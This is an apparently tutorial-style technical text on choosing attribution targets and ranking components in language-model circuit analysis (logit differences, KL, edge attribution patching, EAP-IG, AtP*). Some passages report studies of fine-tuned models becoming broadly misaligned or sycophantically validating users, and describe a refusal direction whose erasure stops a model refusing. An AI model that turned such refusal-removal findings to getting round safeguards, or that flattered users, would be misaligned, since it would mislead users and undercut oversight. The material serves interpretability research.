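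Some popular scores can't be used to answer this kind of question. Sarti and colleagues call an attribution method *target-dependent* if different values of the target always produce different scores. Read literally, this is too strict, since adding a constant to a target changes its value but not its gradient. Gradient methods still depend on the target, but attention weights, which record how much a model draws on each earlier token, give the same ranking whether the alternative is "crying" or "walking".

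A formula with a minus sign in it isn't always a contrast either. One of the targets that Sarti and colleagues tried is the probability of the chosen word with context minus its probability without. The run without context contains no context tokens, so its probability has no slope with respect to them, and subtracting it leaves their scores unchanged. Their other target is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If p and q are the probabilities with and without context, its gradient puts a weight of

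pᵢ(ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL)

on the logit of word i. That is a real contrast, between words the context made much more likely and the rest. On 650 translations with human annotations of the relevant context, these two targets gave the most robust results overall, although accuracy varied widely from one example to the next.

In other studies the behaviour itself suggests the alternative. *Anchoring* is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and began each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or a high number. For a question whose correct answer was 27 days, the anchors were 15 and 49. A control prompt had a string of X's in place of the number. Their target was

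m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option.

Before differentiating m, Owusu and colleagues checked that it followed the behaviour. In all four models they tested, both kinds of anchor lowered m on average compared with the control. The drop in m also correlated with how far the model's average estimate moved towards the anchor, but the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. One likely reason for the weaker correlations is that m depends on only two of the nine options, 15 and 27. If an anchor of 15 makes 21 more likely without changing the logits of 15 and 27, the average estimate falls but m stays the same. Owusu and colleagues accept that other targets, such as KL divergence or the shift in the average estimate, might highlight different parts of the model.

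They then ranked the connections inside each model. About two thirds of the top 5% for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors. We can't attribute the other third to the change of alternative, because the prompts changed too. To separate the two effects, a test would have to keep the prompt the same and change only the option being subtracted.

### Behaviours with no single answer word

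A refusal may begin with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", so no one token stands for it. One solution is to treat all the typical opening tokens as a single answer. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, measure refusal in this way when they select directions that control it. If P is the total probability of tokens that tend to start a refusal, their measure is

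ln(P / (1 − P)).

As an attribution target, this would compare the average logit slope inside the group with the average outside it, each weighted by the model's probabilities. Its usefulness depends on how reliably the first word indicates the behaviour, and many helpful answers also begin with "I".

For many behaviours, the first word of a completion doesn't show whether the behaviour will occur. In the OpenAI study *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compare whole completions instead. They wanted to know which learned features were responsible for a model becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, typically about two million in their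 work.

Their method starts with a prompt to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and samples a bad completion C and a good completion C′. It then computes the cross-entropy loss of C and takes its gradient g with respect to the activation a at each token of the prompt, in a middle layer. A feature with direction d receives the score

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

where ā is the average activation over a wide range of prompts. This is gradient times change, with the average as the replacement value. A positive score means that setting the feature to its average level should raise the loss, making C less likely. The method averages δ over the prompt's tokens, subtracts the same score computed for C′, and averages the result over many pairs.

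Suppose two features are each 2 units above their average level. With respect to the first feature, the loss has a slope of −0.4 for the bad completion and −0.3 for the good one, which gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and a difference of 0.2. For the second feature, the slopes are −0.2 and 0.1, so the scores are 0.4 and −0.2 and the difference is 0.6. The first feature contributes more to the bad completion, but it contributes almost as much to the good one. The second ranks higher because it makes the bad completion more likely and the good one less likely.

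The subtraction turns the method into a contrast like the one used for single words. In a model that processes text from left to right, activations on the prompt don't depend on what follows, so a is the same for both completions. Subtracting the scores is therefore equivalent to differentiating a single target, the loss of C′ minus the loss of C. If the loss is summed over tokens, this target is the log-probability of the bad completion minus that of the good one.

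Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to 35 pairs of completions and kept the 100 highest-scoring features. For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. Activation differences show what fine-tuning changed, but a feature can become much more active without affecting the bad answers. Comparing activations also requires a second, closely related model, while attribution needs only one.

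They tested both lists by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and amplified it in the well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. The attribution list contained more features that could move a model towards or away from misalignment, and its features had a larger effect on average. Using 148 pairs, they found the same in a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

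The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and adding it made completions aggressive and incendiary. Of all the features on either list, it had the strongest effect when added to the well-behaved models, increasing misalignment by 53% in one study and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't say whether activation differences also placed it in their top 100, so their evidence that activation differences miss relevant features is the two lists as a whole.

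Steering is a stricter test than checking whether the loss changed as predicted, because the model has to write new text and the grader judges the behaviour directly. However, amplifying a feature in a healthy model shows only that the feature can cause the behaviour. Suppressing it in the misaligned model is better evidence that it caused the behaviour there.

A contrast between completions also cancels only what the completions share. If most of the bad ones are bulleted lists and most of the good ones are paragraphs, features for lists will score highly. Kim and colleagues mention that a search for training examples with gradients like those of harmful data returned lists, bullet points and maths questions. Pairs should therefore have the same format and length as well as the same prompt.

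Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions sampled from the model, since the aim is to find what caused them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes the loss on fixed completions written in advance, for 400 concepts injected into a model's activations. Fixed text makes the examples easier to compare. But if the model would never have written that text, there is no actual behaviour to explain, and the scores show what would make the text more likely.

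### Directions inside the network

A target can also be a number from the middle of the network. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that many chat models have a single direction in their activations that controls refusal. Erasing the direction stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses as its target the projection onto this direction, or how far the activation points along it, at the last token of the prompt in layer 15 of a small Gemma model. The study takes the gradient of this number at layer 5 and scores each learned feature by how closely its direction lines up with the gradient, summed over the prompt.

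The unmodified model did not refuse any of the three test prompts. One was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". Its top-scoring feature was for sexual content, and adding that feature made the model refuse, saying it couldn't produce explicit material. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, adding a high-scoring feature for infectious disease made the model refuse and mention a dangerous pathogen. The score leaves out the feature's activation, so it finds features that would push the model towards refusing if they were active. That suits these prompts, since there was no refusal to explain.

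An internal target captures every wording of a refusal in a single number, and softmax can't flatten it. But it leaves out effects that reach the output without passing through the chosen direction. Suppose component P only raises the projection by 2, while component Q raises it by 1 and also adds 3 to the output target by another route. If each unit of projection adds 1 to the output target, the true effects are 2 for P and 4 for Q, but the internal target gives them 2 and 1. It also can't score anything after layer 15, including the parts that turn the signal into words.

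The direction may also not represent exactly what its name suggests. Researchers usually compute it as the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it may partly represent the harmfulness of a request rather than the decision to refuse it. Steering the model and then reading its answers, as the study did, is a reasonable safeguard, but three handwritten prompts, chosen because they were close to the border between compliance and refusal, are a small sample. According to the study, the projection may also saturate on prompts the model already refuses, which would weaken the gradient where an explanation is most needed.

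### Long completions

The probability of a whole completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

ln P(y|x) = ln P(y₁|x) + ln P(y₂|x, y₁) + …

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its target and excludes punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in a whole answer over several passes. It multiplies each term in the sum by 0 or 1 so that only some positions count.

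Each term takes the earlier words of the answer as input, so those words can receive scores too. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, "noir" is attributed mostly to "Le chien est", but if only the prompt can, "black" scores highest. In a test on 120 factual questions, the model's own words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen warns against concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. When a summary contains an invented fact, the words just before it may score highest even if a passage in the source document prompted the invention. Anyone looking for that passage should keep the generated words fixed and score only the document.

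Dividing the sum by the number of tokens changes nothing within one completion, because it shrinks every component's score by the same factor. It matters when the target compares completions of different lengths. Take an answer of 200 tokens and a refusal of 10. Component A raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. Component B raises the answer's first token by 1 and lowers the refusal's first token by 1. The scores for the answer minus the refusal are:

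| | Sum of log-probabilities | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | 1.9 | 0 |
| Component B | 2 | 0.105 |

The sum is the exact log-ratio of the two texts' probabilities, but it makes A look almost as important as B, although A only makes all text slightly more predictable. Averaging removes A, but it counts B's effect on the refusal 20 times as heavily as its equal effect on the answer. Scoring the same number of opening tokens from each completion avoids both problems if the behaviour shows early. Refusal seems to show early, because when Cheng and colleagues trained directions to control it, they got much better results from the first 64 tokens than from full responses of 512.

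A few tokens can dominate even within a single completion, because the factor 1 − p gives more weight to tokens with a low probability. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.05, the factors for the 19 add up to 0.19 and the factor for the one is 0.95, so that one token carries 83% of the weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces behaviour back to training examples, considers the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) as an alternative. The slope of the log-odds has no factor of 1 − p and is the weighted contrast with rivals that Wang and Wang proposed for image classifiers. All 20 tokens then have equal weight, and the low-probability one carries 5%.

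Which weighting is better depends on whether the surprising token is part of the behaviour being explained. If the token is an arbitrary first name, 83% is far too much. If it is where the model starts to refuse, 5% is too little, because the words after "I'm sorry" are nearly certain once that phrase has appeared and give little information about why the model refused.

Cheng and colleagues choose the positions by comparing two runs. They add a refusal direction to a model's activations, generate a response, and feed the same response to the unmodified model. At each position, the target is the logit of the next word the steered model predicts minus the logit of the next word the unmodified model predicts. They skip positions where the two words match and average the scores over the rest, about 40,000 of 154,000 positions in one Gemma model. Both runs process the same text, so they don't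 need to correct for length, and each position has its own alternative word.

To check that two words per position were enough, they repeated the analysis with a target that covers the whole vocabulary. It is the KL divergence from the unmodified model's probabilities to those of the run being scored, minus the divergence from the steered model's probabilities to the same run. The results were very similar, and the algebra suggests why. When we expand the two divergences, most terms cancel, and what remains, apart from a constant, is

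(p₁ − q₁)z₁ + (p₂ − q₂)z₂ + …,

where p and q are the steered and unmodified probabilities and z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits of the run being scored. This is a logit difference spread over every word, weighted by how much steering changed each word's probability. Where steering moves most of the probability from one word to another, it is nearly the same target as the simple difference between those two.

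## Ranking the parts of a language model

Researchers usually rank a language model's parts to find a *circuit*, a subset of its components and connections that can produce one behaviour on its own. The standard test case is *indirect object identification*, which means completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with Mary, the indirect object. GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, does this well. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for the task, largely by hand, and researchers often compare automatic methods with it.

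### From two prompts to a circuit

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the whole procedure, which starts with pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a sentence like the one above, and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". The corrupted prompt repeats no name, so it gives little basis for predicting Mary over John. Across 1,000 sentences, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name averaged 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones.

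This corruption picks out components that depend on the repeated name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that replacing every name while keeping the sentence's pattern would instead pick out the components that carry the names.

Attribution patching can score every head and MLP using one backward pass and stored activations from both prompts, but a circuit also includes the connections between components. In GPT-2, each head and MLP adds its output to a running total that later components read. An *edge* therefore connects each component to every later one that reads its output. Corrupting an edge changes what one receiver gets from one sender, while the sender's other receivers still get its original output.

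Syed and colleagues estimate the effect of this change by *edge attribution patching*. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The gradient at the receiver's input is the right one to use because that input is a sum. If the sender's contribution changes by some amount, so does the whole input.

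Hanna and colleagues use the logit difference as a target by setting L to its negative. A positive score then means that corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference. Suppose a sender's output is (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, so the change is (−1, 0). If the gradient is (−0.4, 4) at one receiver and (0.5, −3) at another, the edges score 0.4 and −0.5. These scores mean that the sender's clean output should raise the logit difference through the first receiver and lower it through the second. The sender's score as a component is the sum of its outgoing edge scores, −0.1, which makes it look almost irrelevant.

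GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the input embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receiving inputs, because each head reads the running total in three separate ways, while each MLP and the final output read it once. Of the possible pairs, 32,491 connect a sender to a later receiver, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching needs only the usual two forward passes and one backward pass to compute 157 differences and 445 gradients, which it then multiplies pair by pair.

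The next step is to select a circuit. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute values. The resulting circuit can include, for example, an edge into a head whose output feeds no other part of it. Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backwards from the model's output. At each step, they consider only edges that lead into something already in the circuit, and add the one with the largest absolute score along with the component it comes from. Afterwards, they delete any component that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit.

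The last step is to test the circuit with everything else replaced. The model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted run. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their senders output during this mixed run, so a sender with corrupted inputs passes on the damage. If c is the value of the target in this run, and b and b′ are the full model's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, then

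faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this target, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the corrupted prompt. For indirect objects, a faithfulness of 0.6 corresponds to a logit difference of 0.03 + 0.6 × 3.77 = 2.29, which makes Mary about 10 times as likely as John. In the full model, the difference is 3.80 and Mary is about 45 times as likely.

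### Averaging over blended prompts

Edge attribution patching takes the slope only at the clean prompt, which can hide important components. Suppose the target F depends on two components, A and B, and each has an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If F needs both, we can write F = AB, and its slope in A is B. If either is enough, F = A + B − AB, and its slope in A is 1 − B. The slope for each component therefore depends on where we take it:

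| Where the slope is taken | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over five blends | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Exact patching can miss the same components. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying corrupted activations into a clean run, one at a time, finds two components when the model needs both but misses them when either is enough. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run does the reverse.

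Hanna and colleagues' version, *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients*, or EAP-IG, averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts. If x and x′ are the lists of token embeddings for the clean and corrupted prompts, the score with m steps is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × the sum over k = 1, …, m of ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)).

With five steps, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. The last row of the table assumes that A and B rise in the same proportions. With one step, the only blend is the clean prompt itself, and the method is the same as ordinary edge attribution patching.

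Hanna and colleagues chose five steps after trying between 2 and 50 on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on one task, but every larger number they tried gave similar results. Three would probably have been enough, but they used five to leave a margin. This takes about five times the computation of the ordinary method. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps. They suggest it needs fewer here because a clean and a corrupted prompt are much more alike than a photograph and a black image, or because finding a good circuit does not require accurate scores.

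Their other results support the second explanation. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of exact patching more accurately than the ordinary method, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact one. But its top 50 or so edges matched those from exact patching more closely, and those edges matter most in a small circuit. Simply averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks.

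### Changing the target on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues ran the full procedure on GPT-2 small for six tasks:

| Task | Example prompt | Target | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | the sentence about John and Mary | logit difference | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | logit difference | 0.88 | −3.22 |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | probability difference | 0.81 | −0.46 |
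| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" | logit difference | 6.12 | −6.72 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | probability difference | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Hypernyms (category names) | "diamonds, and other" | probability difference | 0.21 | −0.07 |

The probability difference is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Hanna and colleagues used it for prompts with several right answers, because summing logits over groups of different sizes makes little sense.

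They scored edges with each task's own target, using ordinary edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact patching. They also ran EAP-IG and exact patching with KL divergence from the clean run's probabilities. EAP-IG can use KL because KL's gradient is zero at the clean prompt but not at the other blends. They measured faithfulness with the task's own target in both cases.

With that target, EAP-IG matched or beat the ordinary method throughout. The gain was about 0.1 for small circuits on the later-years task and at least 0.2 at every circuit size on the capitals task. On verb agreement, the ordinary method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it scored an essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. In tests on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task, EAP-IG also did better wherever the two methods differed.

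On the indirect-object task, with the logit difference as the target, exact patching quickly produced circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6. All three methods used the same target, so the shortfall came from errors in the gradient estimates rather than from the logit difference itself. Hanna and colleagues did not see this shortfall with KL, which is evidence that changing the target can reduce the estimation error, although a gap between gradient and exact scores could also close because the exact scores got worse.

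A circuit can contain most of the right components and still be unfaithful, because the few it lacks may be essential. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the ten heads EAP-IG ranked highest for indirect objects all belonged to the 26-head circuit. But Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit from ordinary edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components, and found that its faithfulness was zero.

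The choice of target made the clearest difference on the hypernym task. With 2,000 edges, the EAP-IG circuit based on KL was fully faithful, while the circuit from ordinary edge attribution patching was only half as faithful. Neither circuit based on exact patching was as faithful as the KL circuit from EAP-IG. Exact patching scores each edge separately and doesn't measure how well a set of edges works together, so gradient scores can select a better set even though they are used as a substitute for exact ones. The alternative to KL on this task was a difference in probabilities, so the result doesn't show that KL is better than a logit difference.

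Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this success because the KL circuit might have reached full faithfulness by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

### Components that lower the correct answer

Suppose four heads contribute 4, 2, 2 and −2 to a logit difference of 6, and nothing else contributes. A circuit with only the first two heads also gives 6, so its faithfulness is 1 even though it lacks half the heads. Leaving out only the negative head gives 8 and a faithfulness of 1.33, which could look like an even better result. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

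Using absolute scores helps, because a head that strongly opposes the answer then ranks as high as one that strongly supports it. KL also helps in the final test, because it counts any departure from the full model's output as an error, including the rise from 6 to 8. But it would not detect that heads are missing from the circuit that gives exactly 6, unless those heads also affected other words. Heimersheim and Nanda add that KL responds to many output changes unrelated to the task.

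Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the choice of target can hide negative heads even without gradient error. They used exact activation patching on GPT-2 small with 500 indirect-object sentences, restoring the clean output of one head at a time in the corrupted run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads.

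The 26-head circuit contains two *negative name movers*, heads that make the model less likely to give the right name. They are heads 10.7 and 11.10, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it. When the corrupted prompt replaced the second "John" with "Mary", measuring either the logit difference or KL revealed both heads, but measuring the probability of the right name revealed only 10.7.

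Measuring effects by probability can hide negative heads because a probability cannot fall below zero. On the corrupted prompts, the original right answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The average effect was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the threshold for a negative head, two standard deviations below the average, was −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and missed the threshold, which it could have reached only by removing nearly all of the remaining probability.

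Heads with equal and opposite effects on log-probability can therefore have very different effects on probability. Suppose Mary has a probability of 3%, and one head raises its log-probability by 2 while another lowers it by 2. The first head raises the probability by 19 percentage points, and the second lowers it by 2.6. A gradient estimate multiplies each change in log-probability by 3%, which gives +6 and −6 points. It would rank the two heads equally, although it predicts an impossible probability of −3% for the second. The floor at zero makes negative heads look small in exact patching, but not in a gradient ranking of a single prompt.

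Zhang and Nanda made the problem worse by replacing all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones. The probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and measuring probability then revealed neither negative head, though measuring the logit difference still revealed both. Adding random noise to the embedding of the second "John" instead left the original answer with a probability of 0.13, and measuring probability then revealed both heads.

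With the second name swapped, the logit difference still detected only 7 of the 13 heads in the main classes of the circuit, and only one of the three *name movers*, the heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead, almost every combination of target and corruption found all three. So for the name movers, the choice of which words to corrupt mattered more than the choice of target.

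A second experiment concerned where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Earlier work had suggested that the MLPs do this mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the final token of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle ones:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
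| Another subject, such as "The Colosseum" | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The interventions were the same for both targets. With noise, even which tokens had the larger total effect depended on the target. The evidence for the last token is therefore much weaker when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference instead of probability, and they consider KL a reasonable choice for finding circuits.

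### Thresholds and overly sharp targets

Accuracy and the rank of the right answer change only when an answer crosses a threshold. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3, and restoring one head adds 2.9 while restoring another adds 3.1. By accuracy, the second head accounts for the whole behaviour and the first does nothing, although their effects on the logit difference are nearly equal. These targets have no useful gradient, but researchers can still use them in exact patching, and a sound gradient ranking can look wrong when compared with the results.

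Probability is continuous, but it can make a gradual change look sudden. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In an experiment with GPT-2 medium on the location of the Eiffel Tower, the logit difference rose modestly around layer 17, but the probability jumped. The answer's rank had already jumped around layer 15. A reader who saw only the probability or only the rank might think that a single layer was responsible for most of the change.

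The log-probability is less sharp, but it levels off once the right answer becomes the model's top choice. It also doesn't separate a head that supports Mary from one that supports both names. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each component adds its output to the running total, and the logit difference is roughly linear in that total. A head that always adds 1 in Mary's favour gets a score of about 1 regardless of the other heads' outputs, while its effect on the probability depends on them.

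The logit difference can still improve when a patch damages the model. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives logits of 6 for John and 2 for Mary, the right answer on the clean prompt. A patch that disrupts the model and lowers them to 3 and 1 changes the difference from −4 to −2. If the clean prompt gives +4, the patch appears to close a quarter of the gap, although Mary's logit has fallen. Looking at the two logits separately would show this. Using a third name such as "Sally" in the corrupted prompt also reduces the risk of this error, because the logits then don't strongly favour John before the patch.

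Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several targets for every patch and comparing them, since an extra target takes very little computation once the model has run. They prefer continuous targets for finding components. Accuracy is more useful for checking whether a finished circuit still gets the answer right.

### When the target makes less difference

The choice of target doesn't always change a study's conclusions. Wu and colleagues studied how much circuits vary between samples and phrasings, and reached similar conclusions when they used KL divergence instead of a difference in logits or probabilities. This is good evidence that their results don't depend on using either difference. It is weaker evidence that the targets lead to the same edges, because two targets could produce different circuits that vary by similar amounts.

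When a task has one main competing answer, the KL divergence and the logit difference should agree because most of the weight falls on two logits. Cheng and colleagues' two steering targets gave similar results for the same reason. Suppose the clean run gives probabilities of 70% for Mary, 2% for John and 28% for all other words combined, while a blended prompt gives 40%, 30% and 30%. The weights in the KL gradient are then −0.30 on Mary's logit, 0.28 on John's and 0.02 in total on the rest. This is close to 0.3 times the gradient of the negative logit difference, so the two targets should rank edges similarly at that blend.

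The agreement weakens when we average, because the factor of 0.3 varies between blends and between prompts. KL gives more weight to blends where the probabilities have moved far from the clean run, and the last of the five steps contributes nothing. The targets can also diverge when the corruption changes the probabilities of many words. This plausibly happens with hypernyms, since those prompts have several right answers.

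Some disagreements may come from rounding. Exact patching produces very small KL values for most edges, and the usual software computes them by adding larger terms that nearly cancel. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with high-precision values computed from the same logits, and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%.

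In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 19% of edge scores on the indirect-object task were wrong in GPT-2 small and 59% in GPT-2 medium. The errors were in scores below about one millionth, so they could change which minor edges pass a low threshold but did not affect the top 1,000 edges. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, only 38% of the top 1,000 edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. Computing KL directly from the logits, with a formula that adds only non-negative terms, raised this to 99.9%.

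## Where the linear estimate fails and how to correct it

In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding adds little error compared with the linear estimate itself. Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching had ranked far too low. They found two common causes: saturated attention, and positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled.

### Saturated attention

In an attention head, the current position supplies a *query*, and each position the head can draw on supplies a *key* and a *value*. How well the query matches a position's key determines that position's attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values.

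Softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. Suppose an attention head attends to two positions with scores of 5 and 0, so the weights are 0.9933 and 0.0067. The first position's value adds 3 to the target per unit of weight, and the second's adds nothing. Swapping in the first position's key from the corrupted prompt changes its score from 5 to −1, which lowers its weight to 0.269 and reduces the target by 2.17. But at the original score, the slope of the target with respect to that score is only 3 × 0.9933 × 0.0067 = 0.02, so the gradient estimate for a change of −6 is −0.12, which is 18 times too small.

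Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recalculates this softmax exactly. For each replaced key or query, it computes the new attention weights, then multiplies their change by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example this gives −0.724 × 3 = −2.17, which is exact because nothing after the softmax is nonlinear. In a real model, later layers still add errors. Doing this for every key and query takes less computation than two forward passes. In their test on Pythia-12B, with a prompt about the country a city is in, this recalculation accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

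### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly, through the running total that the final layer reads, and indirectly, through later layers that read the same total. Suppose its direct effect on the target is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low.

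The other change in AtP*, called *GradDrop*, breaks up such cancellations. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. GradDrop divides the sum by 23 instead of 24 to make up for the zero, so the score is 12.2 / 23 = 0.53. This is below the true effect of 1, but it ranks the component much higher than 0.1 would.

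GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the added computation. It also loses the sign of the effect. The evidence that it works by undoing cancellation is mixed. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose ranks it corrected most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

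### When other parts make up for a removal

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways a model compensates for a missing component. One is a backup head, which contributes more when another head's output disappears. Suppose head A contributes a = 4 to the target, while a backup head contributes 3 − a if a is below 3 and nothing otherwise. Removing A lowers the target from 4 to 3, so the removal effect is −1. The gradient estimate is −4 because the backup head's contribution has a slope of zero at a = 4.

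Layer normalisation can cause the opposite error. It rescales the running total to a standard size before it is passed to each component, so removing one contribution makes the others larger. A simplified version divides a list by its length. For the list (4, 3), the length is 5, and the target is the first number after division, 0.8. Removing a component that supplies 3 of the 4 leaves (1, 3), so the target falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32, a change of −0.48. The ordinary gradient estimates this change as −0.22, less than half its actual size. Holding the divisor at 5 gives −0.6, which overestimates the drop but is closer.

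Edin and colleagues identify another form of compensation inside attention, which they call *attention self-repair*. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and both have a value of 1, while a third position has a weight and value of 0. Lowering the attention score of either of the first two positions shifts weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both scores are lowered.

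The algebra is the same as for the probability of an answer. If position j has weight wⱼ, and gⱼ is the slope of the target with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the position's score is

wⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average of all the g's, weighted by attention. It is close to zero whenever the positions with most of the weight carry similar information.

Changing either score alone does nothing here, so the gradient correctly estimates the removal effect. A correction that gives both positions high attribution instead measures the effect of changing both scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the better choice depends on the causal question. If a change earlier in the network would alter both scores, the joint effect is the relevant one.

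### Integrated gradients

One remedy for saturation is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. To derive it, let a′ be the list of baseline activations and a the actual ones, and move between them along a straight line,

a′ + t(a − a′), with t rising from 0 to 1.

When t rises by a tiny amount dt, component i moves by (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)dt. By the chain rule, the target changes by the sum of (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂aᵢ · dt over all components. Adding up these changes along the path gives the total change in the target. The part that belongs to component i is

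IGᵢ = (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂aᵢ along the path,

and the parts satisfy

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = F(a) − F(a′).

This last property, called *completeness*, means that the scores sum to the difference between the target's values at the two ends. The scores depend on the choice of baseline as well as on the network.

The method recovers the effect of the saturated component in the S-curve example from the first section. Removing an activation of 6 lowered the target by 0.4975, but the slope at 6 predicted a fall of only 0.015. Dividing the path from 0 to 6 into five equal steps and taking the slope in the middle of each gives 0.229, 0.122, 0.045, 0.015 and 0.004. Their average is 0.083, and multiplying by 6 gives 0.498. With so few points, their placement matters, and taking each slope at the end of the step nearer the actual activation, as EAP-IG does, would give 0.35.

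Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so a component's score can differ from the effect of removing it. In the earlier example of a target that needs both A and B, removing either one lowers the target by 1, but each scores 0.5 because moving all components together splits the credit for their interaction between A and B.

A path gives the effect of removing one component only if it changes that component alone. With enough steps the result is then exact, but every component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and that one of their tasks would take about 25 days on one GPU. At ten steps, this method also takes more computation than measuring each effect directly, which needs one forward pass per head.

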